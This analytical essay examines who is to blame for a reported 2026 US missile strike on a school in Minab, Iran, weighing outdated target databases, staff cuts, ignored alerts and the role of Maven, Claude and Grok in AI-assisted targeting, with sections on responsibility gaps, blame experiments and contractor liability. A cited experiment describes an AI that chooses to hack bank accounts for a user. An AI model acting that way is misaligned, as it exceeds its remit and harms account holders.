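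AI can make it harder to show that an attack was an accident. Suppose one country's autonomous weapon fires on another country's ship because of a software fault. The first country would call it an accident, but so would a country that had ordered the attack. Lin discusses a similar case, in which a warship fires a missile and its government blames a rogue captain. He thinks that government would have to show it was not at fault, for example by letting the victims interview the crew, handing over the ship's orders and messages, prosecuting the captain or paying compensation. With an autonomous weapon there may be no captain to interview, so more would depend on the logs and the model itself, which are also what a military would least want to show a rival.

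In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could let one side quickly warn the other that a system has malfunctioned, before the other side decides how to respond. A warning sent before the harm occurs would be especially convincing, because an attacker would rarely want to give up surprise. After the harm, a message saying it was an accident would do little to convince the other side without evidence it could check.

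## The Minab school strike of 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and an American database still labeled it as military. US forces used Maven heavily in the campaign, so people soon asked whether AI had picked the school.

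The Pentagon had not published its investigation by early December 2026, and officials had confirmed little. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the US military showed a map at a 4 March press conference marking a strike at Minab's location. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Nearly everything else about the cause comes from unnamed officials, who may have reasons to blame someone else, or from outsiders' inferences, which others can sometimes check.

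AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reported that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission also concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. If that is right, the missile's guidance worked and the mistake came earlier. The mission blamed US forces for not properly checking what the building was, but its finding doesn't mean they knew it was a school.

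### The morning of the strike

The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* gives the fullest public account of the morning. At about 9:40, school staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father took his son to a supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. The strike damaged at least five buildings in the compound, but reporters could not establish how many missiles hit the school.

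Other accounts report two or three strikes. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second strike hit. If this is right, investigators need to know whether anyone could have called off the later missiles, or whether all were already on their way to fixed coordinates.

Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports the local prosecutor's final count of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and estimates the full toll at 157 to 168. The Public's Radio's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, an early American report, gave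 a toll of at least 165. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Egypt Independent, and several American writers have used figures of 175 or more. The counts based on names are probably the most reliable, although they may miss victims because the blasts left many bodies unrecognizable.

### How a school kept a military label

Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a new fence separated the building from the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened, according to Just Security. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website.

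Unnamed officials said that officers at Central Command nevertheless drew up coordinates for the strike from data that labelled the building as military. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the military's main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report.

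The label was probably correct when somebody last checked it. Kevin Baker, in Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), writes that the agency had not updated the entry since at least 2013, and that the building had become a school years before then. The satellite evidence suggests that the conversion came after 2013. The timing affects the remedy, because a later review might have caught the change, but better analysis in 2013 would not have helped.

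*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) discusses a Sky documentary in which a former DIA analyst described the agency's reviews. The analyst said fully developed targets needed a new check every three to five years, but many records went much longer without one, and the agency's leaders accepted this. If the rule covered the Minab entry and the last update was in 2013, analysts missed two to four reviews before the strike. One reason for the neglect, according to the New York Times story carried by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, is that the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea rather than Iran's navy.

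The reported dates don't quite support another common explanation, that the images were outdated. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about early 2019. The pitch and painted walls were already visible in 2018, so a careful look at the images should have revealed the school, unless they were very poor or older than reported. The clinic in the same compound, which was reportedly also hit, was walled off from the surrounding buildings only in 2022, however, so an image from 2019 could not have shown that change.

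Unnamed officials told the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times that at least one analyst had identified the school about seven years before the strike. The analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the people who developed targets never saw it. Others later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database entry.

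### From an old list to a strike

The compound was probably on a target list long before the war. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that a fixed site would normally come from a list that Central Command has built over decades and that military lawyers review. Dolos' *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* supposes that an old war plan already contained an aim point on the site that later became the school. Both accounts are inferences about Minab based on how the US military usually works.

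The details about the final days come mainly from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes their account, which is more cautious than the title. The officials listed flawed intelligence, old images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had far less time to finalize targets than in earlier wars, and with Maven they did in minutes what used to take hours.

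The Pentagon had also cut about 90% of the staff who worked to prevent civilian deaths, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. The overall figure is plausible because Crootof writes that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people for this work, and a 90% cut would leave about 17.

The larger team might have caught the mistake. If a reviewer needed half an hour for each target, ten people could have checked 1,000 targets in about four twelve-hour days, and so might have finished before the war. One person would have needed about six weeks, which was too long. But Wes Bryant, a former official in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that its list of protected sites was already known to be out of date when he worked there. The cuts stopped the work of updating the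 list, which removed a chance, though perhaps not a very good one, to catch the error.

Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting, an optional procedure that checks the intelligence behind each target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Albergotti's sources said reviewers who saw something odd in the last day or two would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but they didn't know whether anyone had.

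Accounts also conflict on whether the software gave warnings. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed alerts about old intelligence and that officials had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but that it didn't.

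Both could be true if the platform that CNN's sources described was not Maven, or if the software warned that an entry was old without detecting that it was wrong. People who see the same age warning on hundreds of entries may learn to ignore it, yet still expect a different warning if something is seriously wrong. An investigator would need to know which alerts appeared for Minab, who saw them, and whether anyone had told staff what Maven did and did not check.

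Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, it added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed".

Erfan treats this update as a repair of the gap that contributed to the strike. The update shows that such a check was technically possible within months. But a company may add a safeguard after an accident without having neglected a duty before it, and American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of negligence or a defect, partly to avoid discouraging them. It is also uncertain whether the new check would have saved the school. If Maven still had no access to the analyst's 2019 note, it would have needed newer images or public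 sources to find an inconsistency.

### What did the language models do?

The best official description of Maven's role comes from a March talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Stanley said Maven had combined information on enemy positions into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed ways to carry out the attack. His account describes what Maven did once there was a target, but is less clear about how targets got onto the list.

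Baker argues that language models had no part in finding the targets. Maven finds targets using computer vision and programs that combine sensor data, which are years older than the language models Palantir added to it in late 2024. But The Decoder reports that Claude, a language model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces hit about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, and that xAI's language model, Grok, generated 2,000 of them.

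Those numbers may be wrong. The figure for Claude is almost the same as the number of targets US forces struck that day. If it is right, Claude suggested nearly everything they hit, which is hard to reconcile with a target list built up over decades. Somebody may have confused targets struck with targets suggested. The total behind the Grok figure is also doubtful. Baker counts 6,000 targets in the first three weeks, so if US forces had hit 5,000 in the first four days, they would have hit only 1,000 in the next 17.

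Some of the disagreement may be about what "suggest" means. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. If a planner had asked Claude which Iranian naval sites near the Strait of Hormuz to strike first, and Claude had retrieved the Minab compound from the database, it would have suggested the target without detecting anything. Baker and his opponents could then both be right. Baker also worked from product demonstrations and training material, which show what the software can do but not what users asked of it that week.

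A few records could settle most of this. One is the record of when somebody first put an aim point on the school building. If that was before late 2024, no language model in Maven made the original choice, although one could have moved the building up the list later. Another is the log of users' questions to the models in the days before the strike, along with the answers. If Minab appears in an answer, investigators could rerun the question with the database entry corrected. If the school then disappears from the answers, the model was repeating the database's mistake. If it still appears, the model probably made an error as well.

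Checking the Grok figure would require a list of all the targets in those 96 hours, with the program or person that first proposed each one. Even then, a total for the campaign would be evidence about Minab only if it included the school.

### The case against the AI

Within days, some people suspected that an AI system had misclassified the school. AI Realist defended this suspicion, arguing that people could not have prepared so many strikes at once without algorithms and that more outdated records get through at that scale. The suspicion has some support. Investigators examined whether AI was to blame. In Pentagon data reported in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy at recognizing objects was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. The officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg included AI among the causes.

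The scale of the attack makes it likely that staff used software, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't show that the software classified the building. The 60% figure is for recognizing objects in images, while the reported error at Minab was an old label in a database. The officials described people relying too much on AI, which can happen even when every output matches the data supplied. Officials had already said in March that an AI error was unlikely, according to Just Security.

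### The case against the people

Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who spoke to Albergotti, blamed the analysts who collect intelligence and build target lists. The analysts failed to notice the changes in the satellite images, and missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than people, and even an internet search would have found the school.

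Later findings about the database, the 2019 note and the missed reviews partly support Albergotti's reading, since they all concern things that people did or failed to do. The reading is weaker in its comparison with AI, which nobody has tested. A model that searched the web might have found the school, but one that consulted only the target database would have repeated the old label. Albergotti was also writing in March, before officials spoke of overreliance on AI. If staff skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it, people made the mistake, but they might not have made it without the software.

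The finding that people caused the failure is also too broad to act on. The analyst who spotted the school in 2019 did the job properly, and somebody else decided not to connect that analyst's tool to the database.

### The case against the process

Crootof and Baker both look beyond individual analysts to how the Pentagon chose targets. Crootof thinks bad data in a target-selection system probably led to the strike, but she mainly blames the Pentagon for abandoning the methods it had adopted since 2022 to prevent civilian deaths. Some of those methods also used AI.

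The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 is good evidence that an organization can make this kind of mistake without AI. According to Baker, CIA analysts had the street address of a Yugoslav supply office but no coordinates, so they worked out its position from three outdated maps. Bombs hit the embassy, 440 metres from the intended target, and killed three journalists. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's database did not record the move. Each reviewer relied on the previous review, so the same mistake was repeated in what looked on paper like several independent checks.

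Baker goes further than Crootof and objects to the speed itself. Kahn and colleagues note that in exercises, 20 soldiers with Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in 2003. Baker argues that people caught errors in the meetings and disagreements that disappeared. He cites John Fyfe, an American officer who studied the 2003 Iraq war and found that shifts led by more cautious British officers had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. Fyfe's finding is suggestive, but the British officers also worked under stricter rules about what they could attack, so their slower pace may not have been the reason.

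Baker also overstates how fast the work went at Minab. By 2024 the Army's goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision. Baker writes that nobody was going to search for the school at such a pace. But US forces struck about 1,000 targets in a day. At that rate, 20 people working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each target, which is enough time for an internet search. The real number of staff isn't public, and people presumably checked many of the targets before the war began. It may be more useful to ask why nobody had made such a search part of the job.

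### The case that AI amplified an old fault

Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the false record. They argue that AI turned old intelligence into strikes faster and on a larger scale, and left people less time to doubt that intelligence. Just Security similarly argues that if Maven took in the DIA's labels without checking them, it may have made an old mistake look like the result of fresh analysis.

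AI could do this without making any error of its own. Suppose one entry in every 500 on the target list is old and conceals a civilian building. If US forces strike 100 targets from the list in a day, they should expect to hit an average of 0.2 such buildings. If software lets them strike 1,000, they should expect to hit two. They would hit ten times as many civilian buildings even though the model was just as accurate.

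Whether this applies to the school depends on its place on the target list. President Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, so a naval compound near the Strait of Hormuz might have been among the first 100 targets anyway. If it was further down, a slower campaign would have reached it later. Iran closed its schools that same morning, so a missile that arrived a day later would probably have destroyed an empty building. The planners' ranking of targets would therefore be better evidence of AI's part in the deaths than any general measure of Maven's speed.

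### Testing each link

The table applies the four kinds of cause and the counterfactual test to each link in the reported chain.

| Link | Evidence | Kind of cause | Would correcting it have prevented the deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database kept the old military label | Unnamed officials, supported by satellite images | Organizational cause | Almost certainly |
| The 2019 note never reached the target database | Unnamed officials | Integration fault | Probably, if somebody had acted on it |
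| Nobody recognized the school in the images | Inferred from the reported age of the images | Operator error, if reviewers had the images and enough time | Probably |
| The Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff | Unnamed officials for the numbers, a named former official for the effect on the protected-sites list | Organizational cause | Possibly |
| US forces struck over 1,000 targets in a day | Widely reported | Organizational cause | Possibly |
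| Officials ignored alerts about old intelligence | Three unnamed sources | Operator error or organizational cause, depending on who decided | Probably |
| Maven did not flag the entry | Unnamed officials | Model error only if this was part of Maven's job | Possibly |

The label passes the test most clearly, because military experts told Albergotti that Central Command would have removed the building from its list if it had known the building was a school. The links that involve checking are less certain. An alert would have helped only if it had led somebody to a different source, because officials who checked the same database again would have confirmed the mistake, much as the reviewers did before the Belgrade bombing.

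Maven's failure to flag the entry is the hardest to classify. If its specification included finding contradictory intelligence, and that intelligence was among its inputs, the failure was a model error. If Palantir is right that this was never the software's task, there was no model error, and the staff who expected a warning had misunderstood their own system. Investigators would then have to ask who trained the staff and whether anyone had corrected the misunderstanding. Investigators might also find an integration fault if the software could have spotted the problem but had no access to the 2019 note.

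The officials' list of causes is not a ranking, and "overreliance on AI" could describe a minor factor or a decisive one.

### Conclusions that don't depend on the AI's role

The school could have become a target in three main ways. A language model may have proposed it, Maven may have retrieved it from an existing list, or a planner may have taken it from an old war plan and used Maven only to prepare the strike. In all three cases, a corrected database entry would very probably have prevented the deaths, unless a model found the building in new images without using the database. Even then, a reviewer who looked the building up would have seen that it was a school. Reports that the coordinates came from DIA data also make that exception less likely.

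Removing the language model, by contrast, would help only if it had proposed the target, and would leave the old label in place for the next planner. Connecting the analysts' tools to the database would help in every version of events, as would checking each fixed target against a source outside the database. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could do this check automatically by comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending anything odd to a person. AI may therefore help prevent similar strikes, even if it contributed to this one.

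The people who plan and approve an attack have a duty to verify the target, whatever role AI plays. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence already showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

Whether the operators made an error depends on what the software did. If an alert about the Minab entry appeared on a screen and an officer with time to investigate dismissed it, that officer made a serious mistake. If superiors had told staff to ignore such alerts to keep up the pace, those superiors were mainly at fault. If no alert appeared and the staff had good reason to think that Maven checked for old intelligence, they may have made no error. A record of which alerts appeared and who dismissed them would help answer this question more than proof of whether Claude or Grok had ever named the school.

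## Blaming the AI and clearing the AI

The Pentagon holds the records that could show what the software contributed to the Minab strike. Until it publishes them, nobody outside the Pentagon can disprove a claim that blames the AI or clears it. Some of the people making these claims have something to gain. Their claims may still be true, but knowing who benefits helps a reader decide which evidence to look for.

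| Finding | Who gains if it is wrong | How it helps them | Warning sign in an inquiry report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI caused the harm | Commanders who set the pace or approved the target | Their decision looks like a malfunction that an update can fix | All the recommendations concern software, with nothing on how long reviewers had |
| The AI caused the harm | The agency that kept the data, or the headquarters that cut the staff | Few people ask where the model's inputs came from | No rerun of the model with corrected inputs |
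| The AI was not at fault | The vendor | It keeps the contract and avoids an expensive repair | "Worked as designed", with no specification or tested error rate |
| The AI was not at fault | Officials who promoted the system | They can keep it in use | Only the vendor or the officials' own staff tested it |
| The AI was not at fault | Senior officers | A junior operator takes the blame | Operator error, with nothing on what the screen showed or what else the operator could have done |

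Wrongly blaming the AI or wrongly clearing it leaves the real cause in place. An agency might retrain a model when the problem was an outdated database entry, or retrain an officer when the model was faulty.

When Lufthansa's fares rose sharply after its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, the company blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that companies "can't hide behind algorithms" (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, *Hiding Behind Machines*, 2021). The system may well have raised the fares, but Lufthansa had decided to let it set them.

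AI can also get the blame through carelessness. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* covers the F/A-18 that a Patriot missile shot down in 2003. An automatic classifier labelled "AI" as the main cause, although Patriot's software was not a learned model. A 2004 news report attached to the entry described a military investigation that had traced the shootdown to operators. A count of AI accidents based on such labels would include this one.

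It is easiest to clear the AI of blame when its job is narrowly defined, as Palantir defined Maven's after the Minab strike. Investigators should then ask who agreed to that definition.

Records can also make a person's part in a failure easier to see than the software's. *Bad, Mad, and Cooked* (Devitt, 2022), which is about moral responsibility in human-AI military teams, examines Palantir's marketing for its language-model platform. Palantir promised a secure record of what operators and the AI did, but its public material did not explain how operators could check the model's answers. Such a log could prove that an officer approved a target without showing whether the officer had any way to spot a mistake by the model.

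### The operator as a crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. This can happen by accident or by design.

One of her main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found problems throughout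 the plant's management, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

The commission was probably right about that, since the pumps would have kept cooling the core. But a working water gauge would probably have prevented the meltdown too. The operators' actions and the lack of a working gauge both pass the counterfactual test, so the test doesn't justify naming only the operators in the headline. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident, but objects that people blamed them for much more than they controlled. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often this happens.

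Some operators are partly at fault but take too much of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its backup driver was looking at her phone. She could have watched the road, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the year before, and the car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact, according to Devitt. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

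Devitt applies the idea to armed forces. Militaries tend to attribute civilian deaths to "bad apples", who meant to kill, or "mad apples", who had lost the ability to make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples": good people whose organization has put them in situations where they can't make good decisions, and who are then unfairly blamed or blame themselves. Devitt argues that people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to choose. People who were misinformed don't deserve blame unless they kept themselves uninformed.

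*Bad, Mad, and Cooked* is a philosophical argument and contains no experiment. It proposes that analysts who interview people about how they reached a decision also ask about responsibility, and that militaries assess targeting AI as they would any other workplace hazard. If a military asked its reviewers about responsibility before an accident, it might learn that they didn't feel able to reject a recommendation. Their answers would still need checking against the logs, because people can feel responsible for things they couldn't have changed.

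### Is there a responsibility gap?

A crumple zone puts blame on the wrong person, but some philosophers worry that there may be no right person to blame. Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that neither can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does when it behaves in ways neither could have predicted. Society then has to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

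Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that chooses to bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong people. Its commander did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer. Sparrow argued that using such weapons would be wrong because a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death.

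Johannes Himmelreich replied in 2019 that commanders do have control over the harm and can be responsible for it because they are in command. A known error rate strengthens this reply. A commander can't predict which aircraft a classifier will mislabel, but may know that it mislabels one in 500. If 1,000 friendly aircraft will pass the battery, the commander can expect about two wrong labels and can be held responsible for accepting that risk. The reply is weaker if nobody could have measured the rate, or if the model fails in a way that no test suggested.

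It also makes the commander responsible for taking a risk, which is less serious than choosing to kill. The legal philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that people may still want to punish somebody for the death but find that nobody deserves punishment. That desire could make the operator a crumple zone, because the operator is the easiest person to find.

Others think people create most of these gaps through design and can close them. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are several gaps with technical, organizational and legal causes, and that designers should make sure somebody understands the system well enough to answer for it. Helen Nissenbaum had already listed four barriers to accountability in 1996: too many people contribute to a program, programmers treat bugs as inevitable, users blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting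 liability for it. Contracts and rules could change at least the last of these.

The design view is more convincing for systems like Maven than for Sparrow's imagined weapon. A military can name the person who must verify each target and give that person enough time and a second source. If it does neither, the gap results from its own choices. A buyer who never asked for a model's test results and a commander who never read them have equally weak excuses. But design can't guarantee that someone will be at fault every time, because a system can fail even when the buyer, commander and reviewer were all careful.

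### How people divide blame in experiments

Whether the public tends to blame the person or the machine affects which excuse is likely to work. In three surveys published in 2019, Bertram Malle and colleagues described a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone deciding whether to bomb a terrorist compound and risk a child's life. More than 80% of those willing to judge the machines thought the attack should go ahead, whoever was deciding. But the pattern of blame for each decision differed between the pilot and the machines, perhaps because people thought the pilot was more closely tied to the chain of command. A later review, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021), also found that people apply the same norms to humans and machines.

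Awad and Levine (2020) and six colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. Participants rated each on scales up to 100. When only one had made a mistake, that one got most of the blame, whether human or machine. When both had, the human's rating was higher in all five studies:

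| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two-driver cars | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Shared control compared with a single driver | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. The same kind of articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The direction of the effect is consistent, but the effect in the national sample is less than a sixth as large as in the first study. The first three studies also combined ratings of blame with ratings of causal responsibility, which can differ. A more telling result is that a machine in the main driver's role scored 68 when its supervisor was another machine, but 57 when its supervisor was human. The machine made the same mistake in both cases, so having a human supervisor seems to have lowered its score.

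Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found a much larger effect in the other direction. In their story, a person uses an AI that makes money by hacking bank accounts. About 160 people read one of three versions and rated each party's blame, again up to 100. The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the individual differences.

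| Who chose what | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | 0.96 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 | 0.44 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the crime, but they blamed people more than AIs. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks, participants rated the person's blame at about 94, which was 20 points higher than they had rated the AI's in the same position.

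Ratings also depended on how the story was told. When the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests, ratings of the user fell, but ratings of the AI barely changed. When it described the AI as a language model plus a separate tool that carried out the hacking, blame on the user fell from about 50 to 28. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could have blamed one party more without blaming another less. An inquiry report that describes the software in five parts and the reviewers in one could therefore lower the blame on the reviewers without changing the facts.

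In an experiment with 149 participants at a German university, Feier and colleagues tested whether delegating to a machine reduces punishment. Each participant solved puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would decide another participant's bonus. The agent was either another person or an equally accurate program. Participants could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, or €4. After a failure, those who had relied on the program received 12.96 units on average, compared with 8.53 for those who had used their own answers (p = 0.041). Delegating to a person made no significant difference (8.26 against 7.29).

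Feier and colleagues concluded that delegators had shifted blame to the program but not to the person. The evidence for that contrast is weak. The program improved the delegator's pay by 4.4 units and the person improved it by 1.0, a difference of about 3.5. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 2.7 for that difference, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 20% of the time. The program's effect is also small, at roughly 0.24 on the scale in the table above. Participants don't seem to have exploited it, because they were not significantly more likely to delegate to the program (56%) than to a person (46%).

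Other recent results conflict too. Carro and Lagnado cite one 2025 study in which people blamed self-driving vehicles more than humans, another in which they attributed more responsibility to AI in everyday teamwork, and a third, in healthcare, that found little difference. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes an earlier experiment based on publicized AI failures. When the failure involved a moral violation, participants judged the AI more harshly but not the organization, programmers or users behind it. If that result generalizes, blaming an AI could protect the people who fielded it.

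The experimental results are therefore mixed. People tend to blame whoever chose the harmful step, and in several experiments they judged a human more harshly than a machine in the same position. Beyond that, how they assign blame depends on the setting and on who else was involved. Most of these participants also read exactly who had done what, which a military inquiry has to find out.

A further complication in court is that an AI can't pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* asks mock jurors to divide the fault, then removes the AI from the list and has them divide it again. Suppose jurors first give 40% to the AI, 35% to its maker and 25% to the user. Splitting the AI's share in proportion to the other two would give the maker 58% and the user 42%. If the user ended up with 60% instead, most of the AI's share would have "leaked" to the user, much as Elish predicts.

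### Contractors, secrets and the Raytheon suit

American law gives weapon makers a strong defence against such claims. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after a crash off Virginia, and the suit over his death blamed the design of the escape hatch. By five votes to four, the court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect under state law if it meets three conditions:

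- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

These conditions affect which explanation a vendor prefers. A vendor can admit a flaw and argue that the military knew about it and bought the product anyway, without having to show that the product was safe. That argument shifts attention from the product to the military's decision to buy it. The third condition covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a company that tests its model lightly has less to disclose.

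The first condition may be harder to meet with a learned model. Engineers can specify a hatch down to its hinges, but a contract for a classifier may state only how accurate it should be and leave the rest to training. Courts do enforce this condition. After Hurricane Katrina, flood victims in New Orleans sued an engineering firm that had worked for the Army. A lower court granted the firm immunity, but an appeals court reversed because the specifications for the work were not reasonably precise.

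The lawsuit over Lieutenant Nathan White, an F/A-18 pilot shot down in 2003, could have tested how the defence applies to automated identification. His widow sued Raytheon, which made Patriot, alleging that the system had misidentified friendly aircraft "with alarming frequency" and that the company knew it. Raytheon replied that the Army had known Patriot's limits, accepted them and used it in the war.

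Drawing partly on a Navy commander's letter about the shootdown, Raytheon also listed seven possible mistakes by the military or the pilot. The tactical director had apparently not called up more data on the target, and nobody had ordered the missile to destroy itself in flight. White might not have switched on his IFF. The military had not connected Patriot to an AWACS that was correctly tracking his jet as friendly. The other three were poor training, an untried arrangement of batteries and a failure to restrict the airspace.

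The list comes from Patriot's maker and, as one would expect, includes no fault in Patriot. It also relies on a legal idea of cause that differs from the counterfactual test. Under Massachusetts law, a later act can be a "superseding cause" that relieves a manufacturer of liability, even if the harm would not have happened without a defect in its product.

No court decided whether Raytheon was right. In September 2008 the Secretary of the Army invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. That December, Judge Richard Stearns (2008), in *White v. Raytheon Company*, accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but he dismissed the suit because he saw no way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without revealing secrets. He did not rule on the Boyle defence or on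 whether Patriot was defective, so the dismissal does not prove that the system worked.

The privilege had ended an earlier suit because the plaintiff, rather than the defendant, lacked the necessary evidence. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The estate of one of them sued Raytheon, General Dynamics and other companies over the ship's defences, which had failed to stop the missiles. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corp*, Judge Winter (1991) held that the estate could not prove its case without secret evidence. Only the government can invoke the privilege, and in both suits the secret material included the military's own rules for opening fire.

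### Paying victims without deciding who was at fault

Foreign civilians have even less chance in court. The United States lets people sue it for some kinds of negligence, but not over events abroad or combat in wartime. Because victims of wartime accidents have no guaranteed remedy, Crootof has long argued for a system to compensate them. In *War Torts*, a 2022 law review article, she proposed that states pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not they broke the law.

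Under such a rule, a family in Minab would have to show that an American missile hit the school, but not whether an analyst, a database or a model had put the school on the list. Crootof expects compensation to give victims formal recognition and some redress, and to give armed forces a reason to prevent accidents. The dispute over AI should also matter less to the victims, because they would receive the same amount whether or not AI was to blame.

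Governments have sometimes paid without accepting legal liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranians killed on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, or about $250,000 for each victim. It also paid $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries in the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But both countries had leverage that an Afghan family lacks, because Iran had taken the United States to the International Court of Justice and China is a major power.

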